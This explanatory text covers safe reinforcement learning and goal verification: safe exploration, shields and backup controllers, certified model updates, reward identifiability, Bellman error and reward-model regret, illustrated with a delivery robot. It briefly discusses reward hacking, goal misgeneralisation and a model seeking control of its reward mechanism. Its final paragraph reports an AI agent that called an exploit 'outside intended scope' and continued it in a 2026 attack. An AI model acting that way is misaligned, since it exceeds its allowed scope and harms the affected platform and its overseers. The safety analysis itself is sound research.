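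If the lower bound on the grip at the charging station is 98%, the test in step 1 allows the robot to go up to 6 metres away, because 98 − 0.5 × 6 = 95. If measurements at 6 metres give a lower bound of 97%, the safe set grows by another 4 metres. A lower bound of 97% at 10 metres extends it to 14 metres, the edge of the stairwell.

Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every point the algorithm measures is safe and the final choice is within ε of the best point it could safely reach. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) gives a similar proof by induction for several safety requirements at once. The starting points are safe by assumption, and the algorithm's lower bounds never fall, so any point it has judged safe remains judged safe. After a limited number of measurements, the set of these points must grow if it still can.

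The robot therefore approaches the stairwell relying on measurements made 4 metres away. If the cleaners have polished only the landing, the grip might drop from 97% to 80% within a metre. The assumed value of L is then wrong, and SafeOpt certifies a floor where the robot will soon slip. More measurements near the charging station would reduce the uncertainty in the robot's estimates but would not reveal the polish.

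"Safe" here also means only that the algorithm keeps the average grip above 95%, so the robot may still slip in one cell out of 20. A slip is acceptable in the middle of a corridor but can be fatal beside the stairwell.

The confidence intervals that the theorem requires are extremely wide. Their half-width is √β standard deviations, where

β = 2B + 300 · γ · log³(t/δ)

Here *t* is the number of measurements, B limits how irregular *f* can be, and γ measures how much *t* measurements can reveal about *f*. With 100 measurements and δ = 5%, the interval extends more than 360 standard deviations on either side, even if γ is only 1. Sui and colleagues note that overly cautious bounds slow the algorithm considerably. Designers who use narrower intervals to speed it up lose the theorem's guarantee.

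SafeOpt also cannot cross an unsafe gap. If a slippery strip separates two good stretches of floor, the robot never reaches the far one. *BOATS* (2024) points out this limitation when applying the method to vibrations caused by heat and sound. This is the right outcome for a robot, but the best point it can safely reach may be much worse than the best point overall.

The method suits problems in which each trial starts afresh. Sui and colleagues tested it on film recommendations and on choosing electrical stimulation patterns for patients with spinal cord injuries, where a bad choice could cause pain. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) applied it to tuning a drone's controller, starting from settings known to work.

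### When each action changes the next state

A driving robot starts each action from wherever the last one left it, so a turn that is harmless in itself may put the robot in a place from which it cannot recover. Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore expand a region of attraction, a set of states from which the policy reliably brings the system back to a target.

They identify such a region with a Lyapunov function *v*, which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If *v* falls at every step from every state where *v* is at most *c*, a system that starts in that set of states stays there and eventually reaches the target. A barrier certificate shows only that the system never enters an unsafe state, whereas a Lyapunov function also shows that it returns to the target.

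Suppose the robot again has to follow a painted line and is *x* metres away from it. Each steering correction multiplies this distance by a factor *a*, which depends on *x* and is not known exactly to the designers. They choose v(x) = x². If the data show that *a* is at most 0.9 within half a metre of the line, the next value of *v* is at most 0.81x², so *v* falls and this strip is a region of attraction. Further out, *a* could still be as high as 1.1, so the robot might drift away.

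The robot can safely collect data up to the edge of the strip. If these data show that *a* is at most 0.95 up to 0.7 metres from the line, the strip expands to that distance, and the designers may also use the new data to improve the steering policy. The strip stops expanding where the steering is too weak to bring the robot back, however much data the robot has.

In the general method, a statistical model predicts the next state and gives a margin of error. A computer checks that *v* falls at each point of a grid, even for the worst next state within that margin. The drop must exceed a small threshold, so that *v* also falls at the states between grid points. With 100 grid points per variable, a pendulum with two state variables needs 10,000 checks, and a walking robot with twelve would need 10²⁴.

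Berkenkamp and colleagues used their approach to train a neural network that balanced a simulated pendulum, and the pendulum never fell. They proved the theorems for an idealised algorithm but ran a practical version of it. The proofs also require an initial policy that is safe near the target, known limits on how abruptly the system can respond, and a statistical model whose margins of error, with high probability, hold for all states and actions at once. A polished floor would violate the last two assumptions, as it did for SafeOpt.

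Value functions can serve as Lyapunov functions. If every state except the target has a positive cost, the undiscounted total future cost falls at each step by the cost just incurred. Reinforcement learning can therefore produce a candidate for *v* as a by-product, but a learned value function is an approximation, so designers must still check that it falls at each step.

### Shields and backup controllers

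Instead of restricting what the learning algorithm may try, designers can let it propose any action and check each proposal before the machine carries it out. A shield is a component that does this and replaces unsafe actions with safe ones. The idea is closely related to the Simplex architecture, an established design in control engineering that has nothing to do with the simplex method for linear inequalities. It has three parts:

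- a complex controller that performs well but that nobody has verified
- a simple, verified backup controller
- a monitor that decides which of the two is in charge

The monitor must switch to the backup controller while the backup can still keep the machine safe. The states from which it can do so make up the recoverable region. Before each action, the monitor checks whether every state that could result lies in this region. If any does not, the backup takes over.

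For the delivery robot, the backup could brake. If the robot drives at 1 metre per second and needs at most half a metre to stop, it can recover as long as it is at least half a metre from the stairwell. A monitor that checks ten times a second must allow for the 10 centimetres the robot travels between checks, so it has to intervene when the stairwell is less than 60 centimetres ahead. A monitor that waited until the robot reached the edge would detect the danger too late for the robot to stop.

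The proof covers the brakes, the monitor, the sensors and the floor, but not the learned policy, so the designers can retrain the policy every night without repeating the proof. This is a large advantage over verifying the network itself, because the fixed parts can be small enough to examine as thoroughly as the seL4 kernel. But the proof still depends on assumptions about the environment. If the polished landing increases the stopping distance to 90 centimetres, the robot will fall even though the shield intervenes on time according to its model.

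Cai, Mao and Lebiere (2026), in *Cognitively-Grounded On-Device Runtime Learning for Ground Robots in Unknown Physical Environments*, tested a backup controller on a four-legged robot that learned while walking through real forests. Their system, CogRun, combined a learning controller with a fixed backup. In 20 consecutive episodes on a forest path, the robot never fell or hit anything, and it completed 19 of them. Three other systems that combined learning with a backup each lost their balance in six or seven of 20 episodes and had two to four collisions. Having a backup was therefore not enough to prevent accidents, and the details of the design mattered.

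The result is encouraging but doesn't establish a low accident rate. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, 20 episodes without a fall rule out only fall rates above about 14%, and the episodes were not independent because the robot was learning throughout. CogRun's monitor also hands over control only after the robot has left its declared safe set. The boundary of this set is 1.2 metres from obstacles, which leaves some room for recovery. The set also requires the robot's body to stay within 15 centimetres of its normal 30-centimetre height. It is less clear that the robot can always recover once its body has sunk that far.

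### When no safe fallback exists

A shield's safety depends on its backup. The delivery robot can brake and wait for help, but an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and a car that stops in a fast lane creates a new danger. Their backups must be capable controllers, perhaps able to land the aircraft or drive the car to the hard shoulder. A backup this capable is harder to verify, which reduces the benefit of separating it from the learned system.

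Sometimes no controller can keep the system safe. Sui and colleagues note that earlier work allowed only policies from which a system could recover, but that such a policy does not always exist. CogRun's one incomplete episode ended in what Cai and colleagues call a dead zone, a place the robot can reach but whose terrain it cannot safely handle. Designers can keep the machine out of any state from which it might not recover, but this may rule out most of the useful states. If the only route to an office runs beside the stairwell and no braking system works there, the shield has to stop deliveries to that office.

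*Learning from Demonstrations Meets Symbolic Control* (Kumar, Anand and colleagues, 2026) deals with a similar problem for a robot arm that learns movements from human demonstrations. Its supervisor divides the possible positions and velocities of the robot's hand into small cells. For each cell and each possible acceleration, it calculates every cell the hand could reach next, allowing for disturbances up to a set limit. It then works backwards from the goal to find every cell from which some sequence of accelerations is certain to reach the goal without a collision. While the arm moves, the supervisor checks whether the learned movement would stay within these cells. If not, it chooses the certified acceleration that departs least from the learned movement.

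In 300 simulated trials, the supervised arm reached its goal 95.67% of the time and never collided. A common alternative, which filters movements using Lyapunov and barrier functions, succeeded 65.67% of the time and collided in 18% of trials. Only 217 of the trials contained obstacles, so these results alone support a collision rate below about 1.4% at 95% confidence. The mathematical argument could support a stronger claim if its assumptions hold.

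Kumar and colleagues list five assumptions. The model must cover every movement the hand could make, and its safe and goal regions must correctly represent the real ones. The arm's actual acceleration must stay close enough to the commanded one, the map of obstacles must match the room, and the safety margin must be large enough for the hand and any tool it holds. Most failed trials ended because the arm ran out of time or exceeded a joint limit. The model describes the hand but not the joints, so the supervisor could choose a hand acceleration that was safe but that the joints could not produce.

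In tests of the supervisor on a real Franka FR3 arm, people pushed the arm by hand, and it recovered and stopped within its 10-millimetre tolerance of the goal. The moving obstacle in one test existed only in software, so the experiment did not test whether cameras would detect a real one correctly. When obstacles move, the supervisor has to recalculate its plan during the task. If it finds no safe plan, the arm may carry out the uncertified learned movement, and the guarantee no longer applies.

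### Learning the shield from experience

Designers who do not know the environment well enough to build a shield might let the machine learn one. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) trains a task policy to earn reward and, alongside it, a backup policy only to avoid violating the specification. When the task policy proposes an action, the shield estimates the probability of an eventual violation if the machine takes that action and follows the backup policy from then on. If the estimate is above a limit, the machine takes the backup policy's action instead.

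The risk limits for all the steps must add up to no more than ε, the total permitted risk. If ε is 1% and a trip has 100 steps, each step could have a limit of 0.01%. Goodall and Belardinelli consider such equal shares too cautious in practice, and one of their alternatives subtracts only the risk the machine has actually taken so far. The specification can also depend on earlier events. For example, a submarine in a game must surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver.

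The theorem holds whatever the task policy does, provided the backup policy is safe enough in every starting state and the shield's risk estimates are correct. RECREG's three modes differ in how the shield gets these estimates.

| Mode | Source of the risk estimates | When the guarantee applies |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | The designers know the probability of every outcome of every action | From the start of training |
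| Model-based | The system counts how often each action leads to each outcome | After enough trials of every action in every state |
| Model-free | The system learns the risk directly, without a world model | When learning has converged |

In the last two modes, the designers must also assume that the danger of an unsafe action becomes apparent within a known number of steps, H. For example, a car that is too close to an obstacle to stop will hit it soon.

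The number of trials in the model-based mode is on the order of

(H/ε′)² · |S| · log(|A| · |S| / δ)

for each combination of state and action. Here |S| is the number of states, |A| the number of actions, ε′ the permitted risk per step, and δ the permitted probability that the statistics mislead. For a robot with 100 cells, four directions, H = 10, ε′ = 1% and δ = 5%, this comes to about 900 million trials per combination, leaving aside a constant factor.

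The main difficulty is that the combinations include "beside the stairwell, drive towards the stairwell". A simulator can run many trials, but a real robot would have to try this action again and again before the theorem guaranteed that the shield would prevent it. The exact mode avoids this but requires complete knowledge of the environment's dynamics. RECREG therefore still has the problem at the junction, because without prior knowledge the guarantee starts only after the dangerous learning is over.

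The experiments are consistent with the theory. Goodall and Belardinelli report that RECREG reached the required safety level in almost all of their small test environments, mostly grid worlds and simple games, with the exceptions mainly among the larger ones. In two environments that required a safety rate of 99%, the exact mode reached 99.7%, and in one that required 95%, it reached 100%. In a fourth, it reached 95.1%, below the required 96% but within the margin of error. The main comparison averages the last 100 training episodes, so it measures how safe the systems became rather than how safe they were while learning. A version for larger problems, which uses neural networks to predict what will happen next, also had few violations in an Atari game, but its guarantee depends on the accuracy of those predictions.

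### Training policies that are easier to verify

Ma and colleagues, who combined conformal prediction with reachability analysis, also use the verifier's results during training. Their method, ReCORS, trains a policy and a model of an unknown environment together. It rewards the policy for completing its task and for keeping the states it might reach, with a margin for prediction errors, away from unsafe ones. Training starts with a short horizon, which grows by one step whenever the policy is safe over the current horizon, or after a fixed number of rounds.

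The final check uses 1,000 journeys to calibrate the margin and 2,000 new ones to estimate how often the policy is provably safe. If a fraction *p* of N new journeys passes the check, the guaranteed probability of safety is

(p − √(ln(2/δ) / 2N)) · (1 − α) · (1 − δ)

Ma and colleagues set the permitted miss rate α to 10% and δ to 5%, so the guarantee is only about 83% even if all 2,000 journeys pass. Smaller values would raise it, but a smaller α also widens the margin, so fewer journeys would pass the check.

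The test tasks ranged from balancing a pole on a cart to steering a simulated car with 72 state variables. On the pole task, none of the five rival methods gave a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps, whereas ReCORS gave one for at least 50. In some drone tests, two rivals gave guarantees for as many steps as ReCORS, but only because their drones had learned to hover almost motionless, which met the safety requirement without completing the task.

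ReCORS's guarantee covers the finished policy, not the training process. Training begins with random actions to learn how the environment responds, which is harmless in a simulator but could be disastrous beside a real stairwell. If the designers retrain the policy, it will visit different states, so they will need new calibration data.

### Accepting an update only when the data support it

The owner of a deployed robot will eventually want to replace its policy with a better one. The designers can use records of what happened under the old policy to evaluate a new one without trying it in the building. Seldonian algorithms do this with a statistical safety test. They use part of the data to choose a new policy and the rest to test whether it meets the requirement with, say, 95% confidence. If it fails the test, the algorithm reports that it has found no acceptable solution, and the owner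 can keep the old policy.

Suppose the old policy used a shortcut on 100 of 1,000 trips, damaging two parcels on those trips and nine on the other 900. The new policy would use the shortcut on half of all trips, and the damage rate must not exceed 2%. The damage rate was 2% on the shortcut and 1% elsewhere, so the designers expect 1.5% under the new policy. But two failures in 100 trips are also compatible with a true rate of about 6%, in which case damage on the shortcut alone would bring the new policy's overall rate to 3%. The algorithm therefore rejects the update until it has more data. If the old policy had never used the shortcut, the records would provide no information about it.

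The more often a system is updated, the stricter each test must be. If each test accepts a bad policy at most 5% of the time, a robot that receives a new policy every night will probably receive a bad one within a year if most of the candidates are bad. To keep the total risk over 365 updates below 5%, the designers would have to limit the risk to about 0.014% per update, which requires more data for each test.

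Safe policy improvement is a related approach. As Delgrange describes it, the algorithm keeps every world model consistent with the data and accepts a new policy only if it is an improvement under all of them. This resembles planning with a robust Markov decision process. Existing methods need a lot of data and work mainly for small, discrete problems. Some theory now extends the guarantee to deep reinforcement learning, but Delgrange finds no practical algorithm yet that uses the world model to choose actions.

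The guarantee also only compares the new policy with the old one, usually on total reward. If the robot falls down the stairs once in a thousand trips under the old policy, it may fall as often under the new one, or more often if the reward from extra deliveries makes up for the falls. Designers who want to rule this out need a separate test for falls.

### Keeping a certificate through retraining

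Retraining a network normally invalidates any proof about it. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) describes this as the main drawback of letting a language model keep learning after release, more important than the computing time. A released model accumulates benchmark results, reviews by people who try to make it misbehave, and sometimes approval from outside bodies, all of which apply to one particular set of stored numbers. The paper proposes a way for a model to learn without changing the released file, and proves that training cannot take the model outside the range in which the file stays the same. But any useful learning must change the model's behaviour, so the earlier reviews may no longer describe it even if the file is unchanged.

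Designers can instead certify a range of weights in advance. The small network that sets the robot's speed adds the values of two hidden neurons, and this sum is at most 2. Suppose the network now multiplies each value by a weight, *w*₁ or *w*₂, that training can change. If both weights stay between 0 and 1.25, the speed cannot exceed 1.25 × 2 = 2.5 kilometres per hour, which is the limit. If training would set the weights to 1.4 and 1.1, the designers can reduce the first to 1.25, and the proof still holds.

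*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) applies this principle to larger networks. Its method moves each update to a point within a certified safe region, regardless of the data or training algorithm that produced the update. The paper reports that the method prevented models from forgetting earlier tasks at least as well as methods without guarantees. The certificate covers only the property the designers chose. If the new task needs weights outside the region, the designers must either accept worse performance or produce a new proof.

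For large language models, the available certificates are statistical. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) presents a method in which developers declare which subjects an update should affect, and the drift in the model's answers on everything else is then measured. The paper proves that certificates for single updates can be combined into a limit for a whole sequence. The researchers tested this by applying four successive updates, covering medicine, law, policy and corrected facts, to two open models.

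| Model | Drift after four ordinary updates | Drift after four "anchored" updates | Certified limit for the anchored updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 19.0% | 4.3% | 12.0% |
| Llama | 41.1% | 5.8% | 17.6% |

Anchored updates are designed to limit changes outside the declared subjects. Certifying the total drift directly, instead of adding up the certificates for each step, gave tighter limits of 5.2% and 6.8%. The restriction reduced the Qwen model's improvement from the update with corrected facts from 44.8 percentage points to 32.4. The order of the updates also mattered for ordinary training. In a different order, drift in the Qwen model peaked at 56.3%, while anchored drift stayed at or below 4.1%.

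The limits hold only if nobody has used the audit questions to train the models or choose between them. The researchers also did not repeat the four-update test on their second, confirmatory set of questions. Finally, the certificates describe an average over many questions, so an update that reversed the model's answer to only one dangerous question would barely change the result.

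## Why a value function is hard to check against intended goals

The methods described so far compare a system with a requirement that somebody has already written down. Suppose the designers also want to know whether the delivery robot pursues the right goal, and that they can read its value function in full, as a table with one number for every state. Before they could conclude from the table that the robot will do what its owner wants, they would have to establish three things:

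1. The reward function gives high scores to what people want and to nothing else.
2. The value function correctly adds up the future reward in the building where the robot works.
3. The robot's actions follow from the value function and earn close to the most reward possible.

If any of these links fails, the robot can misbehave, and the table of values alone cannot confirm any of them.

### Goals that nobody has written down

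Designers cannot prove that a reward function matches the owner's wish that parcels arrive and nobody gets hurt, because that wish is not a mathematical object. Russell and colleagues gave the same reason for thinking that nobody can verify a specification. The designers could write the wish down as a second formula and prove that the reward function agrees with it, but they would then have to ask whether the second formula matches the wish. Seeing the vacuum cleaner repeatedly dump its own dirt is enough to reject its reward function, but no number of such checks can prove that a reward function is right.

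Großmann argues that human intentions may not define a single target. People disagree, their views change, and a widely used AI system may itself change them. If nobody fixes the intended goal in advance, people can describe almost any harm as "unintended" afterwards, and nobody can test the claim that the system had the right goal. This criticism is strongest for general-purpose systems. It is weaker for the robot in the office building, since everyone there can agree that it should not knock people down the stairs.

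Dalrymple and colleagues accept that specifications are hard to write and discuss several ways to reduce the difficulty. One is to use only bounded specifications, which a system can satisfy completely, so that it gains nothing by doing more. This limits the damage from a bad specification but doesn't correct it. If the vacuum cleaner only has to collect 200 grams of dirt, it may still cheat, but it will stop at 200 grams.

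Designers can also use several specifications at once, or a probability distribution over them. The robot could then be allowed to act only when its plan is acceptable under every specification. This protects against a mistake in one specification, but not one they all share. As with a set of world models, the guarantee fails if the right specification is missing, and adding specifications leaves the robot fewer permitted actions.

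The most ambitious option is to learn the specification from people. In one version, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a human and a machine play a game in which both receive the same reward but only the human knows what it is. The machine therefore does best by asking questions and accepting corrections. However, it still has to infer the reward from the human's behaviour, which may not contain enough information to do so.

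### Many rewards for the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from the behaviour of someone pursuing it. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) recounts Ng and Russell's (2000) results that infinitely many reward functions lead to the same best policy, and that a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy equally good. Watching a perfect courier therefore narrows the possibilities to a set of rewards that fit the courier's behaviour, and this set always includes the zero reward.

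Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward changes nothing about what a robot should do. Neither does potential-based shaping, which replaces a reward R with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential Φ (unrelated to the environment assumptions φ) can assign any number to each state, except that it must be zero where a trip ends. Over a whole trip, the potential of each state along the way is added once and subtracted once, leaving only the potential of the starting state. All policies gain or lose the same amount from that start, so their ranking stays the same. Ng and two colleagues proved in 1999 that this shaping preserves the best policies in every environment.

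Shaping with a potential Φ changes the value function from V to V − Φ. Suppose the robot is three steps from a delivery worth 10 points, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The values of the three cells on its route are 8.1, 9 and 10. If the designers choose Φ equal to V, the new value is zero in every cell. Each step along the route now earns nothing, and a step back from the second cell to the first earns 0.9 × 8.1 − 9 = −1.71. The robot still delivers the parcel by the same route, but an inspector would see a table of zeros. A different Φ could put the highest value beside the stairwell, even though the robot never goes there. An inspector who relies on the table could therefore mistake a harmless robot for a dangerous one, or the reverse.

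*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves that if an agent chooses actions at random but favours better ones, knowing all the probabilities in its policy reveals nothing about its value function. For any value function, exactly one reward would produce both that value function and the observed policy. Suppose a robot can move in four directions from each of 100 cells, so there are 400 rewards to determine. The four probabilities in each cell must add up to 1, so the policy supplies only 300 independent numbers. The 100 missing numbers are the value function's values for the cells. The robot's behaviour depends on the sum of immediate reward and future prospects, so it doesn't show how much comes from each.

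Other kinds of data leave less uncertainty about the reward function. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what would remain unknown even with infinite data.

| Data | What remains unknown about the reward |
|---|---|
| The complete policy of a perfect expert | Everything except which actions are best in each state |
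| The complete policy of an expert who errs at random, less often when errors cost more | Shaping, and how the reward for an action is divided among its possible outcomes |
| Comparisons of whole trips by people who err in the same way | Shaping with an equal potential at every starting point, and rewards for steps that no trip can include |
| Comparisons of parts of trips by the same people | Only the rewards for steps that cannot happen |

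Random errors are useful here because their frequency shows how much better one trip is than another. Under the standard model, raters who prefer one trip 73% of the time consider it 1 point better, and raters who prefer it 95% of the time consider it about 3 points better. Raters who never made a mistake would reveal only which trip is better. These conclusions hold only if people's errors fit the model exactly, which Skalse and colleagues consider unlikely.

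They also show that most of this ambiguity is harmless if the designers use the learned reward only to find the best policy in the same environment, because all the rewards that fit the data then lead to the same actions. The main exception is error-free comparisons, which give too little information about how to weigh risks. The ambiguity can cause problems when the robot moves to a different environment.

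### The room and the blue door

Suppose the designers train the robot in a building where it must deliver parcels to room 12, which has the only blue door. One reward function gives 10 points for reaching room 12, and another gives 10 points for reaching a blue door. In this building the two give the same score at every step, so every policy has the same value function under both. The designers therefore cannot tell the two reward functions apart using demonstrations, comparisons or a full reading of the value table.

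In the next building, room 12 has a white door and the blue door opens onto the stairwell. The robot stands three steps from room 12 and two from the blue door.

| Reward for | Value of heading for room 12 | Value of heading for the blue door |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching room 12 | 8.1 | 0 |
| Reaching a blue door | 0 | 9 |

Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when a trained system competently pursues the wrong one of two such goals. The training building had no blue door that led anywhere else, so the data did not constrain the reward for reaching such a door. What the robot learned about these doors depended on the inductive biases of its learning algorithm.

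A learned reward can fail in a new building even if its doors are the same as in the training building. Say the robot slips 5% of the time when it drives onto a certain cell in the training building, and otherwise arrives safely. The true reward is 0 for arriving and −20 for slipping, an average of −1. A learned reward of −2 for arriving and +18 for slipping has the same average, so it produces the same values and behaviour. If the robot then moves to a building where it slips half the time, the true average falls to −10 but the learned one rises to +8, so the robot will seek out the slippery cell.

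Skalse and colleagues prove in general that wherever the probabilities of the next state differ between two environments, a reward that fits the first perfectly can have any average in the second. Their proof requires rewards that depend on where the robot ends up as well as on what it does. Designers who can rule out such rewards avoid this problem, but not the one with the blue door.

Cao and colleagues prove that an observer can work out a reward, up to an added constant, by watching two agents pursue it in sufficiently different environments or with different discount factors. In a grid with 100 cells and four directions of movement, the observer has 400 equations for the 200 unknown values. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the exact condition under which two such agents are enough. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability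 in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that a researcher who can design the environments freely needs only a few of them to remove all the ambiguity caused by too little observation.

These results are encouraging, but they depend on demanding assumptions. The observer must know how each environment works and what kind of planner each agent is. The two environments must share the same states and actions, and if they are too similar, small errors in the measured policies become large errors in the reward. To tell whether the reward is for reaching room 12 or the blue door, a researcher must also include a building where room 12 does not have the blue door. This is easy for someone who has already thought of door colours, but it would be harder to think of the dozens of other features that happened to accompany every successful delivery.

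### Goals and irrationality

All these results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns its goals into actions. People plan imperfectly, and their mistakes follow patterns. A courier who always takes the long corridor may enjoy the walk, or he may want to be quick but not know about the shortcut.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function and a planner that turns the reward into behaviour. They show that any reward fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. Observing the person in more environments does not help identify the reward, because the planner can also account for what the person does in those.

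A natural reply is to prefer the simplest explanation, as scientists do elsewhere. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and they find that several absurd explanations are about as short as any explanation can be:

- The courier wants nothing, and his planner produces these actions whatever the reward.
- The courier gets a reward for each action he in fact takes, and looks only one step ahead.
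- The courier gets a penalty for each action he takes, and always picks the worst one available.

Each of these programs consists of a description of the courier's behaviour plus a line or two of code. Any other explanation must also contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter. A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to describe human biases in detail, including why an irrelevant number influences what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

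Simplicity also cannot distinguish a goal from its opposite. If "wants speed and plans fairly well" explains the courier's behavior, then so does "wants delay and plans so badly that he usually achieves the reverse". The second program is almost as simple as the first, since it only adds two minus signs. A machine that chose the wrong one would confidently work against the courier.

The argument has some weaknesses, which Armstrong and Mindermann mostly acknowledge. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. The claim that sensible explanations are long is a conjecture, supported by psychology rather than proof. People also judge one another's goals all the time and often reach similar conclusions. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation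 alone, such as what counts as a reasonable mistake. Designers can build such assumptions into a machine, and probably should, but they have to take them on trust because behaviour cannot show whether the assumptions are correct.

### Adding up the future

Suppose the designers have somehow found the right reward function. The value function must then satisfy the Bellman equation in every state:

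V^π(s) = E[ r + γ · V^π(s′) ]

The value of a state is the expected reward for the next step plus the discounted value of the state that follows. The average E depends on the probabilities of the next states, which are facts about the building, so whatever the designers don't know about them also affects the value function. For example, with the same reward and policy, the trip beside the stairwell had a positive value on the 1% floor and a negative value on the 5% floor.

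The average also depends on the policy π. A cell beside the stairwell may have a high value for a robot that steers carefully and a very low one for a robot that does not. If the designers retrain the policy, the old value function still describes the previous policy.

Designers rarely know the true values, so they often measure the Bellman error instead, which is the difference between the two sides of the equation. If it is zero in every state, the value function is correct. If it is never more than ε, the error in the values is at most

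ε / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, this is 100 times the worst Bellman error. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) also proves a lower limit of ε/(1 + γ). So if the worst Bellman error is 1 point, the largest error in the values is between about 0.5 and 100 points.

The range is so wide because errors on the two sides of the equation can cancel. If every value is 100 points too high, the right-hand side is 99 points too high, and the Bellman error is only 1. If each value is instead 1 point too high or too low at random, the average Bellman error is also 1. Two value functions can therefore have the same average Bellman error even when one's values are off by 100 times as much as the other's.

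Missing data cause a worse problem. Suppose the robot's records include a step from the corridor onto the landing, with a reward of 0, but no step from the landing onwards. Under the policy, the robot would drive down the stairs next, for a penalty of 100 points, so the landing is worth −100 and the cell before it −90. A learned value function that assigns 10 to the landing and 9 to the cell before it still satisfies the equation for the recorded step, since 0.9 × 10 = 9. The designers measure a Bellman error of zero, although the landing's value is wrong by 110 points and the other cell's by 99. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that whenever the records lack a step that the policy would later take, infinitely many wrong value functions fit the data perfectly.

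A small average Bellman error is misleading for similar reasons. If the robot visits the landing once in 10,000 steps and the error there is 100 points, that error adds only 0.01 points to the average. The average is informative about a particular starting state if the designers calculate it over the states that the policy visits from there. Records from a different, more careful policy do not provide that average.

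Fujimoto and colleagues found the same problem in five standard simulations of walking and running robots. They used two methods to learn the values of a fixed policy. One directly minimised the Bellman error, and the other repeatedly fitted the values to its own earlier estimates. For the simulated humanoid, with data from a very erratic version of the policy, the mean squared Bellman error was 0.07 for the first method and 484 for the second. But the first method's values were less accurate. They were off by 63% of the average true value, compared with 10% for the second.

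Bellman error did correlate strongly with the true error when the data came from the policy itself and the researchers compared only value functions trained by the same method. The designers can also measure values directly, by running the policy many times from a state and averaging the total reward. The researchers obtained their true values this way, and it works well in a simulator. In the real building, the designers would have to start the robot on the landing many times.

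### From values to actions

A robot can use a value function to choose actions by picking, in each state, the action with the highest expected reward plus discounted next value. Suppose the designers have an estimate of the best achievable values that is wrong by at most δ in any state. The robot's score for each action is then off by at most γδ. It may overrate a bad action by that much and underrate the best one by the same amount, so each choice costs at most 2γδ. Adding up these losses over all future steps, with discounting, gives a total loss of at most

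2γδ / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, this is 198 times the error in the values. If each step earns between 0 and 1 point, a policy can earn at most 100 points. An error of half a point, or 0.5% of that maximum, is compatible with losing 99 points.

That is the worst case, and errors of the same size can also be harmless. If every value is 100 points too high, the robot still ranks its options correctly and chooses the best one. An error matters only if it changes the order of two actions, and a summary such as "accurate to within 1%" doesn't show whether it does.

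In many systems, training produces two networks, a policy that chooses the actions and a value function that helps to improve the policy. Only the policy runs in the finished machine, so the designers could verify every output of the value function and still know little about the policy that controls the robot.

### An accurate reward that leads to bad behaviour

Optimisation causes a further problem when designers learn the reward from ratings. They usually report the learned reward's average error on data like the training data, but they need to know the regret, which is how much true reward the robot loses by following the policy that is best under the learned reward.

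Suppose a robot can choose among 100 routes, 99 of them safe. The best safe route is worth 8 points. The unsafe route crosses the landing and ends in a fall worth −100, but it accounts for only 0.1% of the rated trips. The learned reward is right for the safe routes but wrongly gives the landing route 10 points. Its average error over the rated trips is 0.1% of 110, or 0.11 points, on a scale that runs from −100 to 8. A robot that maximises this reward takes the landing route every time and scores 108 points less than it would on the best safe route, which is the largest loss possible.

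The average error can be small despite the mistake because it weights each route by how often it appears in the data, whereas the robot looks for the route with the highest score. Overestimates are dangerous because this search tends to select them. More careful sampling does not remove the problem. If a thousand routes end in the stairwell, at least one of them makes up no more than 0.1% of the data, however the designers choose the trips to rate. A reward that is wrong about that route alone can have a tiny average error and the worst possible regret. A language model has vastly more possible answers than a robot has routes, so nearly all harmful answers are practically absent from any set of ratings.

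A small enough error does rule this out. If every route makes up at least a share *m* of the data, and the average error is ε, then no single route can be wrong by more than ε/m, and the regret is at most

2ε / m

In the example, *m* is 0.001. To guarantee a regret of at most 1 point, the designers would need an average error of 0.0005 points, 220 times smaller than their current error. If the learned reward scores individual steps instead of whole routes, they also have to divide the bound by 1 − γ.

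Designers can instead limit how far the robot may depart from the data. If it can take each route at most ten times as often as the route appears in the data, it crosses the landing on at most 1% of trips and loses about 1.1 points on average as a result. The same limit stops it from always taking the best route if that route is also rare in the data. Designers can also have people rate the trips the optimised robot makes, then train it again. The raters would soon notice the falls, but each round of training may lead the robot to a new mistake.

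Großmann cites a proof that optimising an imperfect substitute for the true reward can reduce the true reward unless strong conditions hold. He also cites an experiment in which stronger optimisation first improved performance on a more trusted measure and then made it worse.

### Where a language model might keep its goals

The designers of a chatbot may have no value table to read. Some training methods use a value network, but developers can discard it after training. Others, such as direct preference optimisation, adjust the model using people's comparisons of answers, without building a separate reward model. The finished chatbot is a policy that gives a probability to each possible next token.

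The closest thing to a written goal is often the training signal, such as the reward model, the comparisons or the list of principles that developers used. People can examine these, but they show only what training rewarded. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a system may fail to adopt a goal even when it is specified correctly. For example, it might come to seek control of the reward mechanism instead of doing what the people giving feedback want.

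A goal can also be in the text the model is working on, such as the user's instructions or the model's own written plan. This makes it easy to read, but it changes with every task, and the model may not act on it. Großmann quotes one of the OpenAI agents that took part in the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agent correctly wrote that the exploit was "outside intended scope", but continued because the task was otherwise impossible and other agents were doing the same.

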